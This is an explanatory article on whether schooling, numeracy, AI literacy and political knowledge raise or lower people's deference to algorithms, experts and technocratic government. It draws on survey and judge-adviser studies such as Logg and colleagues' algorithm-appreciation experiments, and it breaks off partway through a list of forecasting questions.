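# Does Education Raise or Lower Deference to Automated Authority?

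## What deference to a machine is, and what education is taken to mean

Deference to automated authority means letting an algorithm or an AI system settle a question in place of one's own judgement, or approving of such a system settling questions for others. For example, a driver might follow a route planner against their own sense of direction, or a voter might tell a pollster that software should decide visa applications. Psychologists, political scientists and researchers on human-computer interaction have all studied whether education makes people more or less inclined to defer. Schooling may lower deference by giving people the means to check a machine and the confidence to overrule it, or raise it by teaching respect for expertise and making technology familiar. Published findings point both ways, but some of the conflict is only apparent, because the studies have measured different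 kinds of deference in people with different kinds of education.

Deference here means acting on another's judgement in place of one's own, or approving that another should decide. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on how people respond to chatbots, argues that people defer on hard problems because they see the other party as more capable than themselves. Patients defer to doctors for this reason. The paper contrasts doctors with clocks and calculators, which people use but do not usually treat as authorities, and argues that many users now treat generative AI as an authority, as they would a doctor.

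An automated authority is any algorithm or AI system whose output people treat as settling or helping to settle a decision. Even a simple formula that ranks applicants for public housing has authority over them. A very capable language model has almost none if someone uses it only to tidy up letters.

### Three forms of deference

The most studied form of deference to a machine is taking its advice, where a person sees what the machine recommends but makes the final decision. Experimenters can measure this precisely, for instance by recording how far someone's estimate moves towards the adviser's (the "weight of advice"). Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm and not a person, and algorithm aversion means giving it less. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes people showing aversion as resisting algorithms even where these demonstrably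 outperform human judgement.

Deference takes a different form when an official uses an algorithm to make decisions about someone else. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) uses its title phrase for computational systems through which some people exercise power over others, with examples that include allocating welfare and visas and deciding parole. The claimant or prisoner receives no advice to accept or reject, so for them deference means accepting the outcome without challenging it, while for the wider public it means approving of the practice. Some of the people affected may not know that an algorithm had any part in the decision.

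The most far-reaching form of deference is wanting AI to rule in place of politicians. It resembles what political scientists call technocratic attitudes, or support for government by people chosen for their expertise rather than elected. Since no country is governed by AI, researchers can study this form only by asking about a hypothetical, and people who say yes may be expressing contempt for politicians more than confidence in machines.

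People may show one of these forms of deference without the others. Someone who asks a chatbot about everything from recipes to tax may be horrified by the use of algorithms in parole decisions. Someone who never uses a chatbot may prefer a formula to a planning officer they believe is corrupt. Education could therefore raise one form of deference and lower another.

### Trust and reliance

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the standard definition of trust, from the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, as the attitude that an automated agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Researchers measure trust by asking people about it. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what people do with the machine's advice.

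Trust in a system and reliance on it often differ. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI help, points out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, and may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may also accept advice while holding reservations about its source. A clerk whose employer requires the use of the software's figure relies on it completely, even if the clerk would report little trust in it on a survey.

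Most of what researchers know about the general public and AI concerns attitudes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) collected 251 publications on public views of AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys. A finding that graduates trust AI more than other people do does not show whether they follow it more.

### When deference pays

Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions and gets 60 of every 100 right. If they adopt every answer from an adviser who gets 80 right, they will get 20 more right. If the adviser gets only 50 right, which is no better than chance, they will get 10 fewer right. They follow the adviser equally often in both cases, so how often people follow a machine cannot show whether they were wise to do so.

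Going halfway does not help with the good adviser. Someone who follows the adviser on 50 questions picked at random, and keeps their own answers on the other 50, ends up with 70 right. This is the core of what philosophers call the track-record argument, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out before rejecting its strongest conclusion. If a source reliably beats you, the argument runs, then mixing in your own reasons only lowers your accuracy, and you should replace them with its verdict. Lange replies that even very good sources miss things, and that a user may hold evidence the machine never considered. He would have people defer by default but hold back in four situations:

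- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself;
- there are signs of bias or of recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account.

The disagreement depends on the words "at random". A person who can't tell which answers are wrong does best by copying the better source every time, but a person who can tell does better by overriding the wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the same rate of reliance can produce 100% or 33% accuracy. If an AI is right on 60 of 90 yes-or-no decisions, a person who follows it 60 times could get all 90 right by overriding only the 30 bad recommendations. The same person would get only 30 right by following all the bad recommendations and overriding 30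 good ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates the probability that someone follows the AI from their skill at telling the cases apart.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes judging deference by a person's strategy rather than by the outcome of each decision. On this view, deference is well placed when there is good reason to expect another's judgement to be more accurate than one's own. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, an uncertain person should follow the AI, and the choice remains sensible on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Many experiments instead score people on whether they follow the machine when it is right and refuse when it is wrong, which the paper objects nobody can know until afterwards. Two loan applicants may look identical on paper and receive the same prediction, and then one repays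 and the other defaults. The usual definition would make following the AI appropriate for the first and inappropriate for the second.

It is hard to know when there is good reason to defer. The person in the example knew that one adviser scored 80 and the other 50, but in life somebody has to find that out. A short trial can make a useless system look good, since an adviser who guesses will get at least eight of ten yes-or-no questions right about one time in eighteen. Where nobody ever learns the right answers, a trial is impossible. Premature delegation means giving a decision to a system before anyone can check its competence and correct its errors. A ministry that hands parole decisions to a program on faith has delegated prematurely, even if the program later proves to be right 80% of the time.

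Being able to check a machine's answers can matter more than the machine's accuracy. *In Search of Verifiability* describes a hypothetical AI that sorts images into a thousand classes and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let a user see at once whether an answer is correct. A user who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 82% by accepting the correct answers and working out the rest, and a user who starts at 50% reaches 55%. Even an inaccurate machine can help people who are able to recognise its mistakes, which is one reason to think that education might matter.

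Automation bias means following an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. In one of their cases, which involved no AI, faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, because those in charge found mass embezzlement easier to believe than a software fault.

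All this arithmetic depends on there being right answers. There usually is one for a diagnosis, but people dispute what would count as the right level for a tax, so the case for letting AI rule cannot rest on accuracy alone.

### Four things that go by the name of education

Schooling is the easiest to measure, since researchers only have to ask about years of study or highest qualification. But it shows what someone completed, possibly decades ago, not what they can do now. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tests adults' skills, finds that only 60% of adults with tertiary education reach the third of its five numbered literacy levels.

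Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities, and researchers usually measure it with a short test. In *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues (2024) gave 2,813 American adults eleven questions, some of which involved converting between proportions and percentages. The average score was 6.58. The OECD's test is broader and includes reading graphs and judging quantitative claims. Numeracy is more than a by-product of schooling. *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* cites research in which numeracy explained differences between people that education and general intelligence did not.

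AI literacy is knowledge of how AI works and is used. Researchers measure it objectively, with a test, or subjectively, by asking people to rate themselves. The test in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) has 51 questions, chosen from an initial 107. In *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used both kinds of measure on 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan, most of them with a bachelor's or master's degree. One test question asked which of four classroom tasks suits a high "temperature" setting, which makes a chatbot's output more varied. The answer was brainstorming. For the self-ratings, teachers said how much they agreed with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." The two sets of scores were barely correlated, and there were clear groups of teachers who overrated or underrated themselves.

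*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three other comparisons of this kind, with 2,765 people in total, and found a correlation of .055, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. All three came from one research programme, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it gives no support for using self-ratings as a stand-in for knowledge. When a study reports that people who know more about AI trust it more, the first thing to check is whether it tested their knowledge or asked them to rate it themselves.

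Political sophistication is how much a person knows about politics and how well they can use that knowledge. Surveys usually approximate it with a few factual questions about institutions and office-holders, which measure knowledge better than the ability to use it.

The four overlap. In the survey by Fitz and colleagues, people with more schooling and more political knowledge were likelier to land in the upper half on numeracy. Still, every pair comes apart in somebody:

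| High on | Low on | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Numeracy | A barrister with two degrees who cannot say whether 1 in 20 is more than 4% |
| Schooling | AI literacy | A teacher with a master's who takes a chatbot's invented reference as proof that it looked something up |
| Schooling | Political sophistication | A surgeon who has no idea which body passes the budget |
| Numeracy | AI literacy | A bookmaker who left school at fifteen, works out odds in their head and has never used a chatbot |
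| Political sophistication | Numeracy | A party organiser who knows every committee chair and misreads every margin of error |
| AI literacy | Political sophistication | A machine-learning engineer who cannot name a single minister |

### Why a link need not be an effect

A survey might find that graduates are more willing than others to let an algorithm assess benefit claims. But graduates also tend to earn more, so fewer of them will ever claim benefits. They are younger on average in countries where universities expanded recently, and their jobs may feel safer from automation. People who choose to study, or whose parents steer them towards it, may also have trusted institutions from the start. Any of these could produce the link without a degree having changed anyone's mind. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that something else influences both the education and the attitude.

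Family background shows how large such influences can be. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, adults with at least one tertiary-educated parent score 49 points higher in numeracy than adults whose parents did not finish upper secondary school, on a test where the average is 263. The longer schooling that such parents secure for their children explains some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

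Researchers respond by comparing similar groups. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* gives an example from Austria, where the share of adults with low skills rose by about ten percentage points in a decade. After the analysts adjusted for changes in age, gender and migration background, the rise was about six points. Researchers make the same kind of adjustment to attitude surveys with regression, which estimates how an attitude varies with education among people who are alike on the other things measured.

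The result is a coefficient, and many researchers put every variable on a scale from 0 to 1 to make coefficients easier to read. If education runs from 0 (the least schooling in the survey) to 1 (the most), and support for AI in government also runs from 0 to 1, a coefficient of 0.10 means that the most educated people score, on average, a tenth of the scale higher than the least educated, with the other measured variables held equal. On a five-point agree-or-disagree question, where neighbouring answers are 0.25 apart, that is less than half a step. With six levels of schooling, each extra level is associated with a rise of 0.02. Such a coefficient may be statistically significant even if the two groups mostly agree.

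Coefficients for yes-or-no choices often come from a logistic model and describe changes in odds. Fitz and colleagues asked people to choose between a safe and a risky budget deal. Among those who read about the deals in terms of jobs lost, high numeracy was associated with about 65% higher odds of choosing the risky deal (a coefficient of 0.50). Once the researchers added income, education, political knowledge and some fifteen other traits to the model, the coefficient fell to 0.28, or about 32% higher odds. A good part of the apparent effect of numeracy was therefore due to these other traits.

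Statistical adjustment cannot account for anything the survey left out, such as a person's temperament at sixteen. It can also hide part of education's effect. If a degree raises income, and a comfortable income makes people relaxed about automation, then holding income fixed removes that part of the degree's effect. Random assignment avoids both problems, but researchers can use it only for something like a lesson about AI, not for a whole childhood. Even the feasible experiments are a minority, with survey experiments used in about 12% of the publications that Biały and colleagues collected.

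## Education, trust in experts and support for government by experts

The evidence on education and deference is most extensive for human authorities, because pollsters asked about scientists and civil servants long before they asked about AI. It covers two attitudes that are easily confused, trust in experts and support for government by experts. Someone may believe that scientists are able and honest without wanting them to run the country, while others may want experts in charge mainly because they despise politicians. More educated people trust scientists slightly more on average, but whether they also show more support for government by experts depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

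### Trust in scientists

In October 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,111 adults how much confidence they had in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, report that 84% of college graduates had at least a fair amount, against 73% of everyone else. The gap between the parties was more than twice as wide. Among Democrats 90% had that much confidence, and among Republicans 65%, counting people who lean towards a party as its supporters. The two divisions combine like this:

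| At least a fair amount of confidence | College degree | No college degree |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 96% | 86% |
| Republicans | 70% | 63% |

A Democrat without a degree is more likely to trust scientists than a Republican with one. The pattern is sharper among people with a great deal of confidence in scientists. Among Democrats, 56% of graduates and 37% of non-graduates had that much confidence. Among Republicans, the figures were nearly the same, at 15% and 13%.

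Party can also explain changes that schooling cannot. The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021, during the first part of the Covid pandemic, while Democrats' views stayed largely the same. The number of Republicans with degrees can hardly have changed enough in those twenty months to explain the drop.

The size of an education gap depends on which groups the pollster compares. Pew groups people who started college but didn't finish with those who went no further than high school. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) compared college graduates with people who had at most a high school education, and found 84% against 56%, a gap of 28 points. The choice of groups probably explains only part of the difference between the two surveys' gaps, because the Survey Center counted "some" confidence where Pew counted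 "a fair amount", and the surveys are about two years apart.

Worldwide, the link with education is much weaker. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, gave the same questionnaire to 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Twelve questions covered whether scientists are competent, honest, well-meaning and open to other people's views. The average score was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country showed low trust overall. People with tertiary education scored higher, but the standardised coefficient was only 0.035. With a standard deviation of 0.70 points, that is a gap of a few hundredths of a point between people with and without tertiary education. In most of the countries, the researchers found little or no credible evidence of any link. Trust was no higher in countries whose pupils do better on international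 science tests or whose governments spend more on education.

The true gap may be somewhat larger. Almost all the respondents answered online, and in several countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, the questionnaire was in English or French, which most people there do not speak at home. Cologna and colleagues think this brought in too many educated people, and a survey that misses the least-schooled tends to understate the differences associated with schooling. The model also controls for income and urban residence, through which a degree may have part of its effect. Still, the error would have to be very large for a gap of a few hundredths of a point to approach the American party gap.

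That party gap is not universal either. Cologna and colleagues found no credible evidence of a difference in trust between left-wing and right-wing people in 41 countries, or between liberals and conservatives in 48. Right-wing people trust scientists less than left-wing people do in several European and North American countries, but more in some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa. The researchers suspect that people follow political leaders, who have encouraged doubts about scientists among the right in some places and among the left in others. In the United States, trust in scientists is associated with identifying as liberal but not with identifying as left-wing.

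Support for social hierarchy, which psychologists measure by asking whether some groups should dominate others, predicted trust in scientists better than education did almost everywhere the researchers could pool the answers. People who favored hierarchy trusted scientists less, with a coefficient of −0.098, nearly three times the size of the one for education.

People can trust scientists without deferring to them. Respondents rated scientists' ability above their character: 78% believed that scientists are qualified, 57% that most are honest and 42% that they pay attention to others' views. Only 21% opposed scientists being more involved in making policy, and people with tertiary education were more favourable to it than others. But a scientist who is "more involved" may only be giving advice, and a voter can support that while wanting elected politicians to make the final decision.

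### Counting the people who want experts to govern

The longest-running evidence on expert rule comes from a European Values Survey question that asks whether having "experts, not government, make decisions" as they think best for the country would be a very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad way of governing. In *Technocratic attitudes*, Bertsou and Pastorella (2016) analysed 2008 answers from 26,227 people in 27 EU countries and found the strongest support in Central and Eastern Europe. According to a London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2016), the share answering "good" in 2015 was 83% in Poland, 84% in Romania and about 54% in Cyprus, where it had been under 30% in 2008. More than half of Americans also answered "good".

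Bertsou and Pastorella point out that people may understand the question differently. Some will think of the central bank, some of the cabinets of economists that several European countries appointed during the euro crisis, and others of EU officials or the ordinary civil service. Answers to a single question do not show which of these a respondent had in mind, so we cannot conclude that most Poles want to abolish elections.

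Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, built a longer measure of technocratic attitudes and used it in nine European countries. They treat these attitudes as a combination of three beliefs. The sample statements here come from a similar later survey in *The ideological profile of the technocratic citizen* (Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam, 2024), in which people rated their agreement on a seven-point scale.

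- Expertise is the belief that knowledge and evidence can identify the best solution to a problem. One statement reads "The problems facing my country require experts to solve them."
- Elitism is the belief that an able minority should decide on everyone else's behalf. One statement reads "Ordinary people don't know what policies are good for them."
- Anti-politics is the belief that parties and elections get in the way of good decisions. One statement reads "Political parties do more harm than good to society."

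A full technocrat holds all three beliefs and rejects the populist idea that politicians should follow the will of the people. Someone who agrees only that experts should solve problems may be an ordinary supporter of party politics who wants competent ministers.

To find out how many people hold the whole set, the researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that identifies groups of people with similar answers across many questions and places each person in the group they most probably belong to. Researchers choose the number of groups and name them. In the 2024 study, Bertsou and colleagues chose seven groups, partly by judgement, although eight fitted slightly better on the standard measure. The percentages that follow therefore depend to some extent on choices that other researchers might have made differently.

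Bertsou and Caramani placed about 12% of people in the technocratic group across the original nine countries, and 13% to 20% in Southern and Eastern Europe. The University of St. Gallen's *Technocratic attitudes in Europe and the US* (2025) summarises Bertsou's December 2020 repeat of the study in ten countries. The technocratic share was 15.2% overall and had risen moderately in every country since 2017. The share was 21.5% in Poland, 19.5% in Greece, 17% in Romania and 11.5% in the United States. The 2024 study, which covered nine countries including the United States and Australia, found an overall share of 16.3%, with 22.6% in both Greece and Italy and 14.4% in Germany.

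These percentages are much lower than those from the single question, falling from 83% to 21.5% in Poland and from 84% to 17% in Romania. The time between the surveys cannot explain the difference, because technocratic attitudes rose during the pandemic. Most people who tell a pollster that experts should make the decisions do not hold the other technocratic views.

Many of them are populists. The average scores in the 2024 study, where 7 is the strongest agreement, show how the main groups differ:

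| Group | Share of people | Expertise | Anti-politics | Elitism | Populism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | 16.3% | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Party-democratic | 15.3% | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Populist | 14.1% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Moderate populist | 21.8% | 5.5 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Everyone | 100% | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The party-democratic group is the most comfortable with parties and elections. About a third of respondents fell into three other groups, and most of these respondents gave answers close to the average.

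Populists want expertise as much as technocrats do. Bertsou and Caramani found the same overlap in their earlier data and called it surprising, because populism is supposed to be a revolt against experts. The table also shows that technocrats are no more hostile to politics than the average respondent, and only slightly more elitist. They stand out for combining a strong wish for expertise with a lack of enthusiasm for the will of the people.

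### Distrustful or well educated?

Researchers have described the typical supporter of expert rule in two ways that seem incompatible. The older description goes back to the American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, who argued in 2002 that many Americans want a "stealth democracy". *Who wants technocrats?* (Chiru and Enyedi, 2021) summarises their thesis as the claim that people would gladly be even less involved in politics if decisions were made efficiently by neutral people without special interests, who might be experts or successful business people. Later studies in Finland, the Netherlands and Britain found that this wish was more common among less educated people and those with little political efficacy, the sense that one can influence politics.

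Bertsou and Pastorella also found that people who distrust national political institutions are more likely to support government by experts. In their model, if one person has a 50% chance of calling expert decision-making good, an otherwise similar person who scores one point higher on an index of trust in parliament, government and parties has about a 32% chance. For someone one point higher on an index of belief in democracy, the chance is about 35%. People with more interest in politics were slightly less favourable. Distrust of national politicians did not extend to every institution, since people who trusted the European Union were somewhat more favourable. Education had no detectable link with support when the other factors were held constant, and one more unit of it left the chance at 50%.

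In Bertsou and Caramani's study, technocratic citizens are more educated than populists, more interested in politics, more trusting of political institutions and less likely to be at the extremes of left and right. According to Chiru and Enyedi's reading of the same study, technocratic citizens are also more educated than party democrats, but they trust politics less and are somewhat less involved in it.

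In the 2024 study, Bertsou and colleagues estimated how each trait changes the odds that a person belongs to the technocratic group rather than another. Each step up the education scale multiplied the odds of being a technocrat rather than a populist by 1.16. For someone equally likely to be either, one more step would raise the chance of being a technocrat to about 54%. Against party democrats the figure was 1.10, which would raise an even chance to about 52%. When the researchers compared people within the same country, the figure for party democrats fell to about 1.06 and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. When they ran that comparison separately in each country, they found a clear link with education only in Britain, though each national sample had only about 1,000 people and could easily miss a modest link. Even so, education is associated with only a slight shift in the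 odds, and every group includes a great many graduates.

Technocrats tended to have more political trust than populists and less than party democrats. Each additional step of political trust multiplied the odds of being a technocrat rather than a populist by 1.53, and the odds of being a technocrat rather than a party democrat by 0.80. Whether technocrats appear trusting or distrustful therefore depends on which group they are compared with.

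This explains much of the conflict between the two descriptions. Bertsou and Pastorella divided people into those who liked the idea of expert decision-making and those who did not. In the 2024 table, about 16 of every 100 people are technocrats and 36 are full or moderate populists. Both groups are keen on experts, but the populists are well above average in their hostility to politics. If most people in both groups had said yes to Bertsou and Pastorella's question, the average supporter of experts would look distrustful and not especially well educated, even though the technocrats among them were well educated and not distrustful. This remains an inference because the two studies used different samples, but it fits the figures from both.

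Bertsou and Pastorella may also have hidden part of education's role by controlling for trust, political interest and belief in democracy, since schooling may work through all three. Before adjustment, they found that more educated people were slightly less favourable to experts in many Western European countries, including the Netherlands, but not in Central, Eastern or Southern Europe. The Dutch study of stealth democracy similarly attributed its education gap to the weaker sense of influence and lower satisfaction among people with less schooling.

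The wording of a question also affects who agrees with it. People can choose "experts, not government" to express opposition to the government, whoever the experts are. One of the two statements that Chiru and Enyedi used was that the country would be governed better if politicians "got out of the way" and non-political experts became ministers. Populists can agree with that as readily as technocrats.

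An experiment in Austria separated these two attractions. In *Why do people like technocrats?*, Marlier, Kaltenegger and Ennser-Jedenastik (2025) showed 3,072 people short descriptions of a new minister of economic affairs and a new minister of education. Each minister was randomly described as either a long-standing member of the conservative People's Party or someone with no party. The minister's previous job was also randomized, and was either office clerk or a relevant senior job (managing director of a retail company or headmaster of a secondary school). Respondents then rated the minister's knowledge of the subject from 0 to 10.

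Relevant experience raised the ratings markedly. But people also thought that party members knew less than non-members with the same career, and gave party members less credit for having the right experience. This penalty disappeared among people who supported the minister's party. Respondents did think a party minister would be better at winning support for a reform. So people who prefer a technocrat may be rewarding knowledge, punishing a party they dislike, or both. Rojon, Pilet and colleagues likewise found across 15 European countries that people preferred professors to members of parliament as ministers, and that distrust of politics was a key predictor of preferring outsiders.

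Education could plausibly strengthen the wish for knowledge and weaken the wish to punish. A question that mixes the two would then show little overall effect. Neither the Austrian experiment nor the European surveys test this directly.

The pandemic gave some evidence of how people with the full technocratic outlook judge governments. According to the University of St. Gallen's summary, they judged governments more favourably where those governments followed the expert consensus, and more harshly in Britain and the United States, where governments departed from it. Their deference to those in power thus depended on whether those in power followed expert advice. This leaves open whether they would accept a machine as the expert.

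### Knowing about politics and judging other voters

Some researchers measure political knowledge instead of schooling. In *Personal or Impersonal Evaluations?*, Rapeli and von Schoultz (2021) used the 2011 Finnish election study to measure people's own sophistication by their factual knowledge of politics and their internal efficacy, which is their confidence that they can understand and take part in politics. They also measured how competent each person thought other citizens were, which earlier research had largely neglected.

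Researchers found that politically sophisticated people supported representative democracy, in which voters elect politicians to make decisions. People's views of others' competence also had a substantial independent influence on how they wanted decisions made.

The reasoning behind this is that each form of government requires something different of citizens. Direct democracy, in which people vote on the issues themselves, requires the most. Representative democracy requires citizens only to choose sensibly between parties, and expert rule requires almost nothing. People's views of how much their neighbours know therefore probably affect which of these they want. Two history teachers who know the same amount about parliament have different reasons to fear or welcome a government of experts if one thinks that most voters follow the main issues and the other thinks that they vote on a candidate's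 looks.

This also bears on the technocratic scale. The statement that ordinary people do not know what policies are good for them is a judgement about others, and agreeing with it counts as part of the technocratic outlook in the 2024 survey. Bertsou and colleagues used it and only one other elitism statement to sort people into groups, because the remaining two did not fit well with the rest.

Education may therefore both raise and lower support for government by experts. People who know more about politics tend to be more supportive of elected government. But someone who has spent years passing exams may also come to think less of people who have not, which would make government by experts more attractive. Surveys that record only the highest qualification would combine the two effects and might show a weak link or none. This would explain why studies of education give such small and inconsistent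 results, but Rapeli and von Schoultz did not test it, and their data come from one country at one election.

Interest in politics cannot be used as a measure of knowledge here, because a person can follow the news closely out of anger. In the 2024 study, technocrats were more interested in politics than party democrats were, but Bertsou and Pastorella found that interest lowered support for experts.

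### Differences between countries

Where a person lives matters more than how long they studied. In Bertsou and Pastorella's data, 17% of the variation in support for expert decision-making was between countries. Living in a country with a communist past made the odds of support about 2.75 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance of support to about 73%. The researchers suggested that people might miss the old regime, in which case older people in those countries should be more supportive of experts, or that they might distrust parties after decades of one-party rule. Age made no difference in those countries, which favours the second explanation.

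Familiarity with technocrats may also matter, but the findings conflict. Bertsou and Pastorella found no effect of having lived under a technocratic government. Semenova, Dowding and colleagues (2025), in *Do citizens approve of technocrats?*, studied 31 European democracies from 1999 to 2021. They found that people were significantly more favourable to technocrats in countries that appointed many technocratic ministers year after year than in countries that appointed a few sporadically. Economic conditions made no difference, but support rose substantially where people increasingly saw the government as corrupt.

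Chiru and Enyedi used a 2017 survey of 10,719 people in nine European and Latin American democracies. Support for government by experts was highest in Romania, the Netherlands and Brazil, and lowest in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom, but no country had a majority opposed to it. The strongest predictors of support were low political efficacy and authoritarian values, followed by the belief that corruption is a major problem. Lack of education did not predict support, and neither did staying out of public life. People who were active in civic groups were more favourable to experts, as were, to some extent, people satisfied with democracy.

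Chiru and Enyedi had thought that education could either raise or lower support for government by experts. People with little schooling might have less patience with party quarrels and want someone to end them, while highly educated people might warm to experts as people like themselves. The absence of a link could mean that these effects cancel out. It could also reflect the sample. By design, only 10% of respondents had left school after lower secondary education or earlier, and 40% had a university or advanced vocational education, so the survey was not well suited to measuring the views of the least educated.

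The United States and Australia had the smallest technocratic groups in the 2024 study, at 12.1% and 12.5%. The populist group in the United States was larger, at 19.1%, so an American who wants experts to take over from politicians is less likely to be a technocrat than an Italian or a Greek who says the same. For *Technocratic Attitudes in the World*, Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam also put their statements to about 17,000 people in 17 places, including Brazil, Japan, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey, to find out whether people there who hold one of the three beliefs tend to hold the others.

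Corruption may affect trust in scientists as well as support for expert rule. Cologna and colleagues found that trust in scientists was slightly higher in more unequal countries, largely because of corrupt countries, mainly in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. They suggest that people there may see scientists as a trustworthy alternative to a corrupt political elite. The statistical test behind this was weak, and they call the support tentative. If they are right, a good part of people's deference to experts depends on the conduct of the politicians whom the experts would replace, and more schooling would not change that conduct.

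## Numeracy and the use of algorithmic advice

Surveys about experts record what people say they want. To see how far people act on another's judgement, psychologists run judge-adviser experiments, in which a participant (the "judge") makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant has moved:

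weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, the adviser says 200, and the final answer is 150. The person has moved halfway to the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. Anyone who sticks to 100 has a weight of 0, and anyone who switches to 200 has a weight of 1. A few people overshoot the advice or move away from it, which gives a weight above 1 or below 0. Researchers either reset these weights to 1 or 0, or discard the extreme cases.

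Putting more weight on advice isn't always better. Someone whose adviser is a randomly chosen stranger should usually split the difference, which is a weight of 0.5. In practice people move only 30% to 35% of the way, because they overrate their own judgement. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. The only unique predictor of the weight was information suggesting that the advice was good. The word "algorithm" may itself suggest this, perhaps more strongly to some people than to others.

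### Identical advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave everyone the same advice and changed only the description of its source. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All of them then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below his actual weight. Some read that it was the average estimate of past participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

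Other participants forecast where ten songs would stand in that week's Billboard chart, or played matchmaker and predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another. The algorithm label raised the weight every time:

| Task | Participants | Human adviser | Weight, algorithm label | Weight, human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
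| Chart positions of songs | 215 | Average of 275 people | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | Average of 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, repeated | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A person's age | 671 | One person out of 314 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking task to 119 researchers, most of them from a society for the study of judgement and decision making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice than to the algorithm's.

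In the last experiment in the table, the algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of all 314 people, and the human adviser was one of them. The best weights would have been about 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person, so participants underused both, especially the algorithm. People can show algorithm appreciation and still defer to algorithms less than they should.

People's confidence in their own judgment also affected whether they chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people whose estimate of airline passenger numbers should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in their own estimates than in a stranger's.

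### Numeracy in the first experiment

The 202 people who guessed the man's weight also took an eleven-question numeracy test. Among those who saw the algorithm label, people with higher scores tended to have a higher weight of advice (a correlation of 0.21). Among those who saw the human label, the correlation was −0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a group of 100 people.

The average weight on advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human label. The correlations imply that someone one standard deviation above the mean in numeracy would have weights of about 0.53 and 0.26, respectively. Because the two links run in opposite directions, numeracy did not predict advice-taking across the whole sample. It may have predicted how much the label mattered. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.02.

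The evidence for this result, which later researchers often cite, is thin. It comes from one experiment, which Logg and colleagues ran before they began routinely preregistering their analyses, and the correlation of 0.21 was barely statistically significant. The result is also odd if numeracy means understanding numbers, because the two labels described the same average, and a participant who saw this had no reason to prefer either. The more numerate participants seem to have favoured the word "algorithm" more than others did, perhaps because they are familiar with calculation and think well of it.

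### Forecasters who ignored the algorithm

For their last main experiment, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 US national security professionals, who make forecasts at work more often than most people, and 301 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Both groups guessed the man's weight again. They also estimated the probability of three events:

- Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016;
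- a North American country, the EU or an EU member state would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016;
- the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017.

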